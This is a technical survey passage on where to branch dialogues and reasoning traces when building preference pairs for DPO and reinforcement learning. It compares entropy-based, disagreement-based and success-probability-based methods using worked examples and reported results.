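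From turn 2 on, two archived games share a history only if they were word for word the same up to that point. That can easily happen with one-word Wordle guesses but should be rare with free-text Taboo clues. The description of the data leaves out how the team found matching histories for the Taboo games.

The labels assume that every turn of a won game was good, which *Playpen* lists as a limitation, particularly for dialogues that include corrections and clarifications. A Wordle game won at the fourth guess contains three wrong guesses, and all three count as good replies, though a wrong guess can still be useful. In one of the paper's Taboo examples, the target word is "transit". The winning player's first clue led the partner to guess "migration", while the losing player's first clue led to "transportation", which is much closer. A first-turn pair from these two games would mark the winning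 player's clue as better.

Such errors would tend to average out if the same model had played all the games. Pairing a won game with a lost one from the same position would then be the one-rollout comparison from the previous section without the ties, and it would mark the better reply as chosen more often than not. But many different models played the archived games. Suppose a strong model wins 80% of its games and a weak one 40%, and their opening clues are equally good. The strong model wins and the weak one loses in 48% of pairings, and the reverse happens in 8%. So among the pairs with one win and one loss, 86% would favor the strong model's opening clue, only because that model plays better later. Training on them would teach the strong model's way of writing clues, which may or may not help.

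### Growing a tree from one conversation

The remedy is for one model to write all the competing replies and play all the continuations. Two systems do this for motivational interviewing, a style of counseling in which the coach draws out the client's own reasons for changing a habit. Both simulate the client with a language model and train the coach with DPO on single replies.

Branching at every turn soon becomes impractical if every branch continues. Suppose the coach speaks eight times in a session, trying three replies each time, and the client answers each reply in three ways. Each step multiplies the number of conversations by nine, which gives about 43 million by the end.

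Long and colleagues therefore branch at two fixed places. The client opens with a greeting, and the coach's first three replies follow without branching, so they never enter a preference pair. At the fourth reply, the coach writes three candidates and the client answers each three times, which makes nine conversations. Each continues for one more exchange and branches in the same way at the coach's sixth reply, making 81 conversations, which run to the eighth reply. The method overview describes drawing branch points from a range of steps so that training explores early and late decisions, but the detailed setup always uses the fourth and sixth replies.

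The shape of the tree also determines whether the fourth or the sixth reply gets more training. Each branching point has three candidates, which form at most three pairs. The tree has one branching point at the fourth reply and nine at the sixth, so up to 27 of its 30 possible pairs are at the sixth.

At each branching point, all candidates answer the same history. A judge, GPT-5.4-mini, rates every coach reply from 1 to 5 on three skills: encouraging the client's talk of change, keeping the client safe from pressure, and empathy. Each skill has its own Q-value, and one candidate beats another only if its Q-values are at least as high on all three skills and higher on at least one. If each candidate has a higher Q-value on a different skill, the two form no pair. This avoids having to weight the skills against each other.

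It is less clear how much the Q-values reflect later replies. The formula multiplies by 0.5 at every message in the tree, including the client's messages, which have no rating. The coach's next reply therefore counts for a quarter of its rating and the one after it for a sixteenth. Suppose an open question at the sixth reply is rated 3 and leads to two replies rated 5, while a piece of advice is rated 4 and leads to two replies rated 2. The question's Q-value is 4.56 and the advice's is 4.63, so the advice ranks higher. If the halving applied only from one coach reply to the next, the question would rank higher, with 6.75 to the advice's 5.5. Under the formula as written, questions with a delayed benefit often wouldn't get credit for it.

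The coach and the simulated client trained together for 13 rounds, with the client rewarded for messages that made the coach do worse. Across four kinds of simulated client, the coach averaged 4.24 on the judge's scale, up from 2.77 before DPO. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 3.99 with the judge's rubric in its instructions. On the most difficult client, a coach trained for twelve rounds against a client that never changed scored 3.10, compared with 4.25 for the full method. The changing client therefore seems to account for much of the gain. No run tested other branch points. The evaluation rated the coach's fourth to eighth replies, so it also omits the opening replies that the training left out.

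*Preference Tree Optimization* comes closer to branching at every turn. At each of the coach's turns, the model writes several replies. After the short look-ahead mentioned in the previous section, an evaluator fills in two questionnaires about each version of the conversation, one on satisfaction and one on the relationship with the therapist. The replies with the highest and lowest scores form a pair if their scores differ by at least 0.1. The conversation then continues from the winning reply and the other branches are discarded, so the number of simulated messages grows in proportion to the length of the conversation. Continuing only from winners brings back some covariate shift, however, because no later pair follows a losing reply such as the assumption about tomorrow.

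The team trained Llama-2-7B, an open 2023 model not yet trained to follow instructions, for seven rounds. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, served as both patient and evaluator. One version used look-ahead, continuing the conversation for five messages after each reply before scoring it, and the other scored each reply immediately. On a combined score from the two questionnaires, the model got 3.45 before this training, the best model without look-ahead got 3.78, and the best with look-ahead got 3.98.

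The gap between the two trained models could be chance ($p = 0.08$), and only the relationship questionnaire showed a significant difference. But the look-ahead version scored higher in all seven rounds, averaging 3.85 against 3.65. The rounds aren't independent tests, since each builds on the one before, but together they are better evidence than the comparison of the two best models. GPT-3.5 also wrote the patients' messages and graded the final conversations, so the result may not hold with real patients or a better evaluator.

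### Equal weight for unequal turns

Per-turn pairs solve one part of credit assignment. Training no longer penalizes the question about the seat for the wrong date, and if the labels are right, each decision gets separate feedback.

The drawback of branching at every turn is that it produces a preference pair even where nothing depends on the response. In the four-turn booking, one pair is about asking for the date, and the other three differ in little more than wording. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ starts at 0.5 for all four, so the pair about the date initially has no more influence than the others.

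The imbalance grows as training goes on. Suppose the model has learned to ask for the date, so that the margin at turn 2 is 2 while the margins at the other turns are still 0. The factor for turn 2 has fallen to 0.12 and the other three are still at 0.5, so about 93% of the total is on turns that make no difference to the ticket. In a whole-conversation pair, all turns share one factor, so learning turn 2 reduces the factor to 0.12 for every turn, and the push on the wording of the seat question weakens too.

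If the labels came from the outcomes of many rollouts of the same two replies, DPO would eventually learn margins that reflect how much the replies differ. Replies with a 0.9 and a 0.3 chance of success would settle at a margin of 3.0, as in the previous section, and replies with chances of 0.52 and 0.48 at only 0.16. In practice, most pairs of replies appear in the data only once, with one label, so a model that can memorize its training pairs will fit the label on a trivial pair as strongly as the label on a decisive one.

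Both tree methods discard some pairs, which helps, but neither reliably removes trivial turns. Long and colleagues require one reply to be at least as good as the other on every skill, but they set no minimum gap. If two replies were equally good and their three Q-values varied independently by chance, one would still beat the other on all three a quarter of the time. In each round, 50 to 70 of the 90 possible pairs passed this filter.

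Noise in the evaluator's scores can produce the minimum gap of 0.1 that *Preference Tree Optimization* requires between the best and worst of several replies, even though the gap looks like a more direct test of whether a turn matters. If scores for equally good replies have a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest and lowest of four will differ by about 0.2 on average, and most of these pairs will pass.

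Long and colleagues tested the judge's labels by having a trained practitioner, who couldn't see the judge's scores, rank 80 of the coach's preference pairs. The practitioner agreed with the judge on 62 of them, or 77.5%. Agreement was 90% in the third round, 65% in the ninth and 75% in the twelfth. The researchers suggest that agreement fell because the coach improved. Early on, one candidate often contained a plain mistake, such as unrequested advice, while later both candidates were competent and differed only in timing or phrasing. The figures for each round are uncertain because each covers only 20 pairs. Agreement on the remaining pairs was probably lower, since these 80 had the widest gaps in Q-value in their rounds.

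## Branching where the model is uncertain

A language model computes a probability for every token it could write next, so we can find the places where it might well have written something else without using a judge or rollouts. The evidence for branching at those places comes from studies of models that solve maths problems and agents that shop on a simulated website, do household tasks in a text game or fix software. These studies used reinforcement learning or distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the probabilities of a larger one. They didn't build preference pairs from dialogues, so applying their results to dialogue is an inference.

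The methods also train the text before a branch, which DPO can't do. *Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) passes part of the credit from each branch back to the steps before it, and success fell by 1.8 to 2.4 points without this. A badly placed branch therefore probably does less harm to these agents than to a DPO pair.

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

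where the $p_i$ are the probabilities of the possible next tokens, or of the possible replies. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and $\log n$ when it has $n$ equally likely options. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the assistant at turn 2 of the train booking asks for the date half the time and assumes "tomorrow" the other half, the entropy of that choice is 0.69 nats. If it asks 10% of the time the entropy is 0.33, and if it asks 1% of the time it is 0.06.

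### Near duplicates

Where the model is confident, two replies to the same history will usually be almost the same, so training on the comparison has little effect. If the assistant asks a question at turn 2 half the time and otherwise makes an assumption, two sampled replies will include one of each 50% of the time. If it asks only 1% of the time, that falls to 2%. Identical replies cancel out of the DPO loss, as all shared text does. A single-reply pair then provides no training signal, and in a longer pair the branch point moves to a later turn that nobody chose.

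He and colleagues base their method on this argument. Their agent works in a sandbox, a software environment that the pipeline can save and restore at any moment. The agent completes a task once, and the pipeline ranks its steps by the entropy of each step's first token. At the top-ranked steps, the pipeline restores the sandbox, has the agent try other actions, and runs the task to the end after each one. An action's credit is its final score minus the average final score of the other actions tried at that step.

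He and colleagues considered branching where a value network, a second network that predicts the final score from the current position, gives conflicting estimates for different actions. They decided against it because their family of methods was designed to work without such a network, and because early in training the conflicts may only reflect the network's own errors. Entropy is computed directly from the model, and they call it well calibrated by construction. That is true of how widely the model's choices spread, but entropy doesn't measure how much the outcome depends on those choices.

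They compared five rules on WebShop, the simulated shop. The figures are success rates over three training runs, with standard deviations.

| Where to branch | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Steps with the lowest entropy | 60.8 ± 1.7 |
| Random steps | 64.5 ± 1.4 |
| Equally spaced steps | 65.2 ± 1.5 |
| Steps with the highest entropy | 67.8 ± 1.3 |
| Steps where a held-out value network sees the largest differences | 68.4 ± 1.2 |

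Each rule had four branch points with four actions each, which makes 13 finished attempts per task. Thirteen independent attempts without branching scored 62.4. The highest-entropy rule beat random steps by about three standard errors and equal spacing by a little more than two. Branching at the most confident steps scored 1.6 points below no branching. He and colleagues say that it hurts, but a gap of that size could be chance. The value network's extra 0.6 points are also well within the variation between runs, so it seems to have added little to the entropy rule in this test.

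### Branches that bunch together

Uncertain tokens tend to occur close together, so a simple ranking can put every branch in the same passage. He and colleagues keep their branch points at least 64 tokens apart for this reason. Yu, Jang and Yu (2026), in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, call the problem localization and measured its effect. (RLVR is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.)

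One study compared five rules for choosing where a model should restart its solution to a maths problem. It first used each rule only to sample solutions within a fixed budget, then trained a model with each rule and tested each model on 500 problems. In the table, variety is the average distance between the embeddings (numerical representations of a text's meaning) of restarts from the same point.

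| Where to restart | Solved, sampling only (%) | Variety | Accuracy after training (%) | Solved within 8 tries after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random points | 10.0 | 0.080 | 61.5 | 81.6 |
| Equally spaced points | 13.3 | 0.085 | 61.1 | 80.6 |
| Steps with the highest attention weights | 14.7 | 0.087 | 62.1 | 80.7 |
| Tokens with the highest entropy | 12.0 | 0.107 | 61.3 | 80.3 |
| Start of the sentences with the highest average entropy | 17.3 | 0.105 | 63.5 | 81.7 |

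Restarting at the most uncertain tokens gave the most varied solutions, but after training, the model did no better than with random restarts. Averaging the uncertainty (entropy) over each sentence and restarting at the beginning of the sentence gave the best accuracy, 2 points above random restarts. In the last column the lead is only 0.1 points, or half a problem out of 500, so the model got more of its attempts right without solving noticeably more problems.

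Averaging uncertainty over tokens works less well for long replies in a dialogue, where it could completely hide a single decision. If the model is evenly split between asking and assuming at one token, that token contributes 0.69 nats, which adds 0.035 to the per-token average of a 20-token reply but only 0.007 to that of a 100-token reply.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization*, treat bunching as a budget problem. Each task gets 16 attempts, of which six are complete solutions and up to ten are branches. Every 64 tokens, the pipeline measures entropy over the next 20 tokens and subtracts the entropy of the first 20 tokens of the same attempt. The larger this rise, the higher the position's priority. To spread the branches out, the pipeline then divides the priority by

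$$(1+L)^{0.2}\,(1+\ell)^{0.2}$$

where $L$ is the number of branches already on that attempt and $\ell$ the number already at that position. Suppose a position in attempt A has a priority of 0.40 and one in attempt B has 0.35. The first branch goes to A, whose priority falls to 0.30, so the second goes to B. Positions at or below 0.25 get no branch, and the pipeline spends the remaining budget on new complete solutions.

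Without the two penalties, average accuracy over five sets of maths problems fell from 66.0% to 63.8% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and from 69.3% to 67.1% for one with 4 billion. But the average weights all five sets equally, even though two are competition sets with only 30 problems each and the others are much larger. For the smaller model, three competition problems account for nearly 90% of the drop. None of the ablations branches at random, so they don't test the entropy signal itself.

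The simplest way to keep branches from bunching is to allow only one per turn. A fixed minimum spacing in tokens could do harm by ruling out whole turns. If the booking's four assistant turns are each 25 tokens long and only those tokens count, a branch at turn 1 would rule out turns 2 and 3 under a 64-token spacing.

### Choosing the turn and the place within it

In *Branching On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) test the choice of turn separately from the choice of token. A small student model works through a task, and a larger teacher model assigns a probability to every token the student wrote. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. To cover more situations, the pipeline picks three branch points in the student's attempt and has the student continue twice from each.

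The pipeline chooses branch points using two signals, the student's entropy and its disagreement with the teacher. Disagreement is measured over 128 tokens and is high where the student gives its own tokens a much higher probability than the teacher does. For agents, the pipeline first selects turns by their highest-scoring tokens, then branches at one of the top three positions in each selected turn.

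The table gives success rates on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, for 140 tasks in settings seen in training and 134 in new ones. The maths column shows the average accuracy on three problem sets.

| Where to branch | ALFWorld, seen (%) | ALFWorld, new (%) | Maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.71 | 46.27 | 40.11 |
| Entropy only | 55.71 | 52.99 | 43.24 |
| Disagreement only | 55.00 | 52.24 | 42.97 |
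| Both signals, always at the first token of the turn | 55.71 | 53.73 | not applicable |
| Both signals | 57.86 | 55.22 | 44.37 |

Of the 274 household tasks, random branching solved 133, entropy 149, disagreement 147, the first-token version 150 and the full rule 155. Seven independent attempts per task, the same number as with branching, solved 134 and scored 39.09% in maths. Almost all the benefit of branching therefore came from choosing where to do it. Chance alone can move such counts by about 8 tasks. The full rule's lead over random branching is fairly convincing, particularly as it also scored higher in maths, but the order of the other four could easily be luck.

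The first-token version is closest to a dialogue pair, because developers usually have the model rewrite the whole reply at the branch turn. It solved 17 more tasks than random branching and 5 fewer than the full rule, so most of the full rule's gain seems to come from picking the right turn.

Measuring entropy only at the first token of a turn is riskier than branching there. If the assistant begins turn 2 with "Sure!" whether it goes on to ask or to assume, the first token's entropy is close to zero, and the rule of He and colleagues skips the turn. Chen and colleagues score the whole turn, so their method can detect the uncertainty after "Sure!", where the next word could be "Which" or "Here".

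### The greeting with twenty phrasings

The main objection to entropy is that a model can be very uncertain about something trivial. Suppose the assistant opens the conversation with one of 20 equally likely greetings. The entropy is log 20, or 3.0 nats, compared with 0.69 for an even choice between asking for the date and assuming it. A rule that ranks turns by raw entropy branches at the greeting, even though the choice of greeting doesn't affect the chance of a wrong ticket.

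The entropy of a reply is the entropy of its meaning plus the average entropy of its wording given that meaning. A choice between two meanings adds at most 0.69 nats, the same as doubling the number of equally likely wordings. If the question and the assumption at turn 2 each have five equally likely wordings, the turn has an entropy of 2.3 nats and still ranks below the greeting.

Wang and colleagues state the general point as an inequality, in which the entropy of a continuation is an upper limit on the information it can carry about the outcome. An even choice between asking and assuming at turn 2 has an entropy of 0.69 nats. If the success rate is 0.9 after asking and 0.3 after assuming, that choice carries about 0.2 nats of information about whether the booking succeeds. The greeting has an entropy of 3.0 nats but carries no information about the outcome. Low entropy is therefore a good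 reason to skip a turn, but a high-entropy turn still has to be checked to see whether it affects the outcome.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the agents were often uncertain only about wording. At the selected branch points, the student gave a combined probability of about 63% on ALFWorld and 69% on WebShop to tokens other than the one it had written. But only 74% of the branches on ALFWorld and 48% of those on WebShop led to a different sequence of actions. More than half of the WebShop branches changed only the text around the same searches and purchases.

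Subtracting the entropy of the opening, as Wang and colleagues do, would keep the pipeline from branching at the greeting, but it would also keep it from branching at turn 2. A 20-token greeting with 3.0 nats of entropy averages 0.15 nats per token, while the choice at turn 2 contributes only 0.035 per token over the same length, so the rise is negative. In their formula, even a position with no rise has a priority of 0.2, which is below the threshold of 0.25.

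### Counting meanings instead of wordings

One answer to the objection is to group replies by meaning and compute the entropy of the groups. All 20 greetings fall in one group, so the greeting has an entropy of zero. The seat question also has an entropy of zero, because "Window or aisle?" and "Any seat preference?" mean the same thing. Turn 2 has two groups, and its entropy stays at 0.69 nats. The drawback is that the pipeline has to sample several replies at every turn and have another model decide which ones mean the same. It can also easily miss rare replies. If the assistant asks for the date 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that none of ten samples will ask for it.

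Some agents make this simpler because they choose from a short list of actions. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ReMAP*, train a model that answers questions about images. At certain moments it can go on reasoning or request one of two kinds of stored visual information. The pipeline ignores wording and scores each moment by

$$u=1-p^m$$

where $p$ is the probability of the route the model actually took and $m$ is the number of new attempts from that moment. The score is the chance that at least one new attempt takes a different route. With two new attempts, it is 0.75 if the model took a route with a probability of 0.5, and 0.19 if the probability was 0.9. A greeting that never changes the route scores zero.

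This score depends on which response the assistant gave as well as on how uncertain the model was. If the assistant asks for the date 10% of the time, turn 2 scores 0.99 in a conversation where it asked and only 0.19 in one where it assumed one. Someone who builds pairs from failed bookings would mostly see the lower score at the turn that caused the failure.

*ComfySearch* (Su, Lan and colleagues, 2026) also measures uncertainty over actions, for an agent that assembles image-generation workflows one component at a time. The agent branches if $\sigma(0.5+0.2\,\Delta H)$ is greater than 0.5, where $\Delta H$ is the rise in entropy since the previous step and lies between −1 and 1. But this value never falls below 0.57, so with the published constants the agent would branch at every step. Its good results are therefore not evidence that branching only at uncertain steps helps.

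In a dialogue, the developers would have to write the list of routes, and the list would limit what the rule can find. If "asks a question" is a single category, asking about the date and asking about the seat are the same route. The rule would then miss cases where the assistant asks about the seat when it should ask about the date.

Replies can also differ in meaning without affecting the result. Yu and colleagues added a training bonus for restarts that differ in meaning from the others at the same branch point. Accuracy was 62.1% without the bonus, 61.6% when the bonus went to all text, and 63.5% when it went only to text that had improved the chance of a correct answer. The differences are small, but they suggest that variety helps mainly when combined with a check on the outcome.

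### Adding a signal from the outcome

Wang and colleagues use entropy only to find candidate positions. To decide how much a position matters, they compare the final scores of all continuations that share the same text up to that point. They call the standard deviation of these scores the Contrastive Branch Value. Training acts more strongly on the text after the branch when the scores vary more than average, and less strongly when every continuation succeeds or every continuation fails.

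Removing this signal lowered average accuracy by about 3 points in both models, more than removing the budget penalties did. This effect is surprisingly large, because the experiment's constants let the signal change the strength of an update by at most 10%. The two small competition sets again account for about 90% of the drop, which comes to four problems out of 60 in each model. On the three larger sets, removing the signal lowered accuracy by between 0.3 and 0.9 points.

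The signal doesn't solve the greeting problem either. Suppose the assistant is equally likely to ask or assume at turn 2, and succeeds 90% of the time if it asks and 30% if it assumes. Continuations from the greeting and from just before turn 2 both succeed 60% of the time. The standard deviation of the scores is 0.49 in both places, because it includes everything still undecided after the branch. The signal can identify late turns where the outcome is already settled, but it can't distinguish the turn that settles the outcome from the turns before it.

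Separating uncertainty that affects the outcome from uncertainty that doesn't requires comparing Q-values, which are equal for any two greetings but differ by 0.6 between asking and assuming. Estimating these values takes several rollouts of every reply, and entropy's main advantage was that it needed none. Entropy could still reduce the number of rollouts by removing turns where the model almost always gives the same reply.

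### Confident mistakes

Branching only where the model is uncertain can miss mistakes that the model makes confidently. If an assistant assumes "tomorrow" 99% of the time, its entropy at turn 2 is 0.06 nats, probably lower than its entropy over the wording of the seat question, so an entropy rule would almost never branch at the mistake. Such mistakes are likely to be common, since the models in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* rarely asked for information they lacked.

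Chen and colleagues' disagreement signal can catch such cases. If the teacher gives the assumption a probability of 0.2 and the student gives it 0.99, their log probabilities differ by 1.6, even though the student's entropy is close to zero. At the greeting, the difference is small if the teacher's greetings vary in the same way as the student's. But the signal misses the problem if the teacher also tends to assume the date. It compares only what the two models would write and doesn't measure how the conversation ends.

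Once the turn is found, a DPO pair also needs a chosen conversation in which the assistant asks the question. An assistant that asks 1% of the time would have to write about 70 replies at turn 2 for an even chance of producing one that asks. A stronger model could write the question instead, though Ma and colleagues' agent learned less from GPT-4-turbo's conversations than from its own replays. In Chen and colleagues' method, the student can learn from the teacher's probabilities for the student's own tokens, so the teacher can make the assumption less likely even if the student never writes the question.

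## Branching where the chance of success changes

Just before turn 2 of the train booking, an assistant that asks for the date half the time and otherwise assumes "tomorrow" has a 60% chance of selling the right ticket. Asking raises the chance to 90%, and assuming lowers it to 30%. The choice of greeting, where an entropy rule tends to branch, doesn't change the chance. A rule that branches where the chance of success changes most would skip the greeting and branch at turn 2. But nobody knows these chances, and estimating them requires finishing the conversation many times from each point. The best-developed methods for doing this come from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result.

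### Pivotal tokens

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes using such a rule to train Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. The method, Pivotal Token Search, looks for pivotal tokens, which are single tokens that sharply change the chance of success. To measure that chance at a given point in an answer, the pipeline has the model finish the answer many times, checks each result against a known solution or a set of software tests, and takes the share that are correct.

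In one illustration, GPT-4o starts a maths problem with a 31% chance of success. This chance was re-estimated after every token from 529 completions, with a standard error of up to about 2 percentage points, and tokens that changed it by 20 points or more were marked. One marked token, "negative", which the model had a 31% chance of writing, turned a probable failure into a probable success. Later the model wrote "(a", which had a probability of 12%, and the chance of success fell again.

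Pivotal tokens are distinct from improbable ones, since the same solution contains tokens with a probability of 0.1 or less that hardly change the outcome. In ordinary DPO, how hard training pushes on a token depends partly on 1 minus its probability. If the whole solution were the chosen text, that quantity would be 0.88 for the harmful "(a" and 0.69 for the helpful "negative", so training would push harder on the harmful token.

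Estimating the chance of success after every token would take too much computing for a whole training set, so the search compares the chance at the two ends of a stretch of text. If the difference is below a set threshold, the search drops the stretch. Otherwise, it cuts the stretch in half and repeats the test on each half until single tokens remain. For an answer of 512 tokens with one pivotal token, this takes 11 estimates instead of 513. The search can miss tokens whose effects cancel. If one token lowers the chance from 0.6 to 0.3 and a later one in the same stretch raises it back to 0.6, the search finds no difference between the two ends and drops the stretch.

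For each pivotal token, the question and the text before the token become the prompt. The chosen response is a single token that raises the chance of success, and the rejected response is a single token that lowers it. Both come from completions that the search has already sampled. In the ticket example, the prompt would run up to "Sure!", and the pair would be "Which" and "Here". The loss does not cover anything after that token.

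The rejected token need not be a mistake. In one of their pairs, the model reaches the correct answer more often if it cross-multiplies than if it multiplies by the two denominators separately. Both tokens lead to valid algebra, so a judge model looking for an error would find none.

Phi-4 was trained with two rounds of DPO. The first used about 250,000 pairs, nearly all from this search, and the second used about 850,000 pairs of full answers judged by GPT-4o. Abdin and colleagues also tested each round alone.

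| Test | Before DPO | Pivotal pairs only | Full answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| ArenaHard (chat, judged by GPT-4) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

Pivotal pairs did better on the two reasoning tests, even though there were fewer than a third as many of them. But the two rounds also used different questions, and neither run shows how well single-token pairs at other places would have done. Abdin and colleagues tuned the model for single-turn questions, so the scores are weak evidence about conversations.

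### Choices the model almost never makes

The size of a change depends on what the model usually does. If the assistant asks for the date only 10% of the time, its chance of success before turn 2 is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36. Assuming "tomorrow" lowers this by 0.06, while asking raises it by 0.54. With a threshold of 0.2, the search would miss turn 2 in every conversation where the assistant assumed the date and find it only in the 10% where it asked.

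Entropy rules miss confident mistakes for much the same reason. For rules based on the chance of success, the remedy is to search successful conversations as well as failed ones, because a rare good decision, if one occurs, shows up as a sharp rise.

### Reading the model's current answer

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), by a team at the software company Salesforce and the University of Minnesota, replaces most of the completions with a short probe. At up to 16 line breaks in a finished solution, the pipeline appends a phrase such as "So the final answer is" and reads the model's probabilities for the next token. These amount to a rough picture of what the model currently believes. The pipeline then compares the probabilities $p$ and $q$ at consecutive line breaks by their Jensen–Shannon divergence,

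$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\frac12\sum_a p_a\log\frac{p_a}{z_a}+\frac12\sum_a q_a\log\frac{q_a}{z_a},\qquad z_a=\frac{p_a+q_a}{2}$$

which is 0 if the two are identical and log 2, about 0.69, if they have nothing in common. The segment with the highest score moved the belief most, and the pipeline branches just before it, so that the new attempts rewrite that segment.

A second version reads the network's inner layers and records how strongly each one already favors the answer that the solution eventually gives. Both versions use the reading only to choose where to branch. Credit still comes from checking the finished attempts, so a poor reading wastes a branch but doesn't mislabel anything. The probe adds about 1% to the computation in a training step for maths and under 5% for programming.

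The team first tested the readings without training. They estimated the chance of success at up to 128 line breaks per solution, from 16 completions each, and had each rule pick ten of them. The error measures how far straight lines between those ten points depart from the full curve. On competition maths, averaged over four models, it was 4.17 for random points, 4.10 for entropy, 4.07 for the probe and 4.07 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rating the importance of each step. The best possible ten points would have given 2.87. The probe covers less than a tenth of the distance from random to perfect, although noise in the curve makes some of that distance impossible to cover. A third reading, which relies on a direction fitted in advance to the model's internal activity, had the lowest error of the rules, 4.00. The team left it out of training because the direction would have needed refitting as the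 model changed.

The training comparison used reinforcement learning on trees of attempts. For each problem, the model wrote four solutions and two new endings for each solution. The rules differed only in where the new endings began. The table gives average accuracy in percent over three maths tests, and over easy, medium and hard programming problems.

| Where to branch | OLMo-3-7B, maths | Nemotron-9B, maths | Qwen3-4B, maths | OLMo-3-7B, code | Nemotron-9B, code | Qwen3-4B, code |
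|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 19.5 | 40.9 | 28.6 | 31.0 | 64.5 | 31.8 |
| Least predictable segment | 20.7 | 40.0 | 28.7 | 29.0 | 62.9 | 31.7 |
| Answer probe | 23.3 | 45.1 | 28.7 | 34.9 | 64.0 | 32.2 |
| Inner layers | 22.2 | 45.1 | 29.6 | 31.5 | 62.8 | 31.4 |

The gain is clearest for OLMo, and reading four tokens of the answer instead of one raised OLMo's maths average further, to 26.8. For Nemotron, two thirds of the probe's lead over the midpoint in maths comes from a test with 30 problems, and the midpoint did better in programming. The differences for Qwen are too small to mean much.

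The team attributes Qwen's result to its new endings being too similar for the choice of branch point to matter much. After training, 63% of the new endings reached the same answer as the original solution, compared with about 5% for the untrained model.

### Critical steps and the theorem behind them

*GPO* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chance of success directly, but for whole steps of a solution instead of tokens. The model finishes the solution four times from the end of each step. A step's advantage is its Q-value minus the previous step's, which is how much the step changed the chance of success. The method selects the step with the highest advantage and has the model continue from there.

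Their theorem concerns DPO on single steps. Suppose the two members of each pair share an opening $s_i$ and differ only in the next step $y_i$, that the reference model wrote both steps, and that the advantage $A$ determines the preference. The model that minimizes the DPO loss is then the one that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i e^{A(s_i,y_i)/\beta}\,\log\pi(y_i\mid s_i)\right]$$

over solutions written by the reference model. In words, the best model imitates the reference model's own solutions, but gives each step a weight that grows exponentially with its advantage. Two greetings with the same advantage keep the same relative probability. At turn 2 of the booking, the advantages of asking and assuming differ by 0.6, as their Q-values do. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of $e^6$, or about 400. An assistant that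 asked 10% of the time would then ask 98% of the time. With $\beta$ at 1, it would ask 17% of the time.

The proof requires labels drawn at random according to the Bradley-Terry model, in which a reply that is better by 0.6 wins 65% of comparisons. If the reply with the higher estimate always wins, the ideal margin has no upper limit. The theorem also covers every step of a solution, so it doesn't show that training should concentrate on one step. Doing so saves computation and avoids noisy pairs, but it has to be justified by experiments.

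The training recipe doesn't quite match the theorem either. As written, the algorithm builds pairs in which both versions contain the critical step and differ only after it. Shared text cancels in DPO, so the training can't reach the critical step. If the assistant's question about the date were the critical step, both versions would contain it, and the pair would teach the assistant what to do after asking. In at least three of the five solutions shown in a user study, the critical step contains the model's mistake. One solution counts a microwave, a lamp and four cars, then calls a stove the fifth object. Splitting after that step leaves the mistake in both versions.

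Yu and colleagues compared training on their pairs with ordinary DPO on pairs of whole solutions, one right and one wrong, for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The figures are averages of three training runs.

| Test | Questions | DPO (%) | GPO with DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 3,250 | 63.20 | 64.25 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 1,320 | 86.05 | 88.48 |
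| MATH | 500 | 82.40 | 86.80 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 14,042 | 57.08 | 58.93 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 2,407 | 48.28 | 51.93 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 30 | 20.00 | 26.67 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 20.00 | 26.67 |

The gains on AIME are two problems each, but every test shows a gain. The comparison changes two things at once, since GPO's pairs share an opening and also split at a chosen step. A separate test with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, isolates the effect of choosing the step. On MATH, PPO scored 87.9% when restarting from the critical step, 79.9% when restarting from a random step, and 79.6% without restarts, so nearly all of the benefit in that experiment came from the choice of step.

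### Thirty rollouts a turn

GPO subtracts the value after one step from the value after the next, which works because nothing else happens between the two steps. In a dialogue, the user speaks between the assistant's turns. If the user mentions Friday after turn 1, the chance of success jumps before the assistant replies. To measure what the assistant's reply contributed, the pipeline needs one estimate just before the reply and another just after it.

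In the four-turn booking, each estimate uses 30 rollouts. The fourth reply settles the outcome, so no rollouts have to start after it.

| Start of the rollouts | Rollouts | Assistant replies | User messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before turns 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 120 | 300 | 180 |
| After turns 1, 2 and 3 | 90 | 180 | 180 |
| Total | 210 | 480 | 360 |

The original conversation took four replies. In general, a conversation of $T$ turns needs $30T^2$ replies, so ten turns take 3,000 and twenty take 12,000. The halving search helps with long conversations but saves little with four turns.

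Even with thirty rollouts per estimate, a turn that has no effect, with a chance of success near one half, will show a change of 0.2 or more about 15% of the time. The decisive turn 2 will show a change that large roughly 85% of the time. With four rollouts per estimate, as in GPO, the whole booking takes only 64 replies, but a turn with no effect shows a change of 0.2 or more 73% of the time. Yu and colleagues found that more completions improved results up to about 12 per step. Their method made data preparation for DPO take 1.8 times as long.

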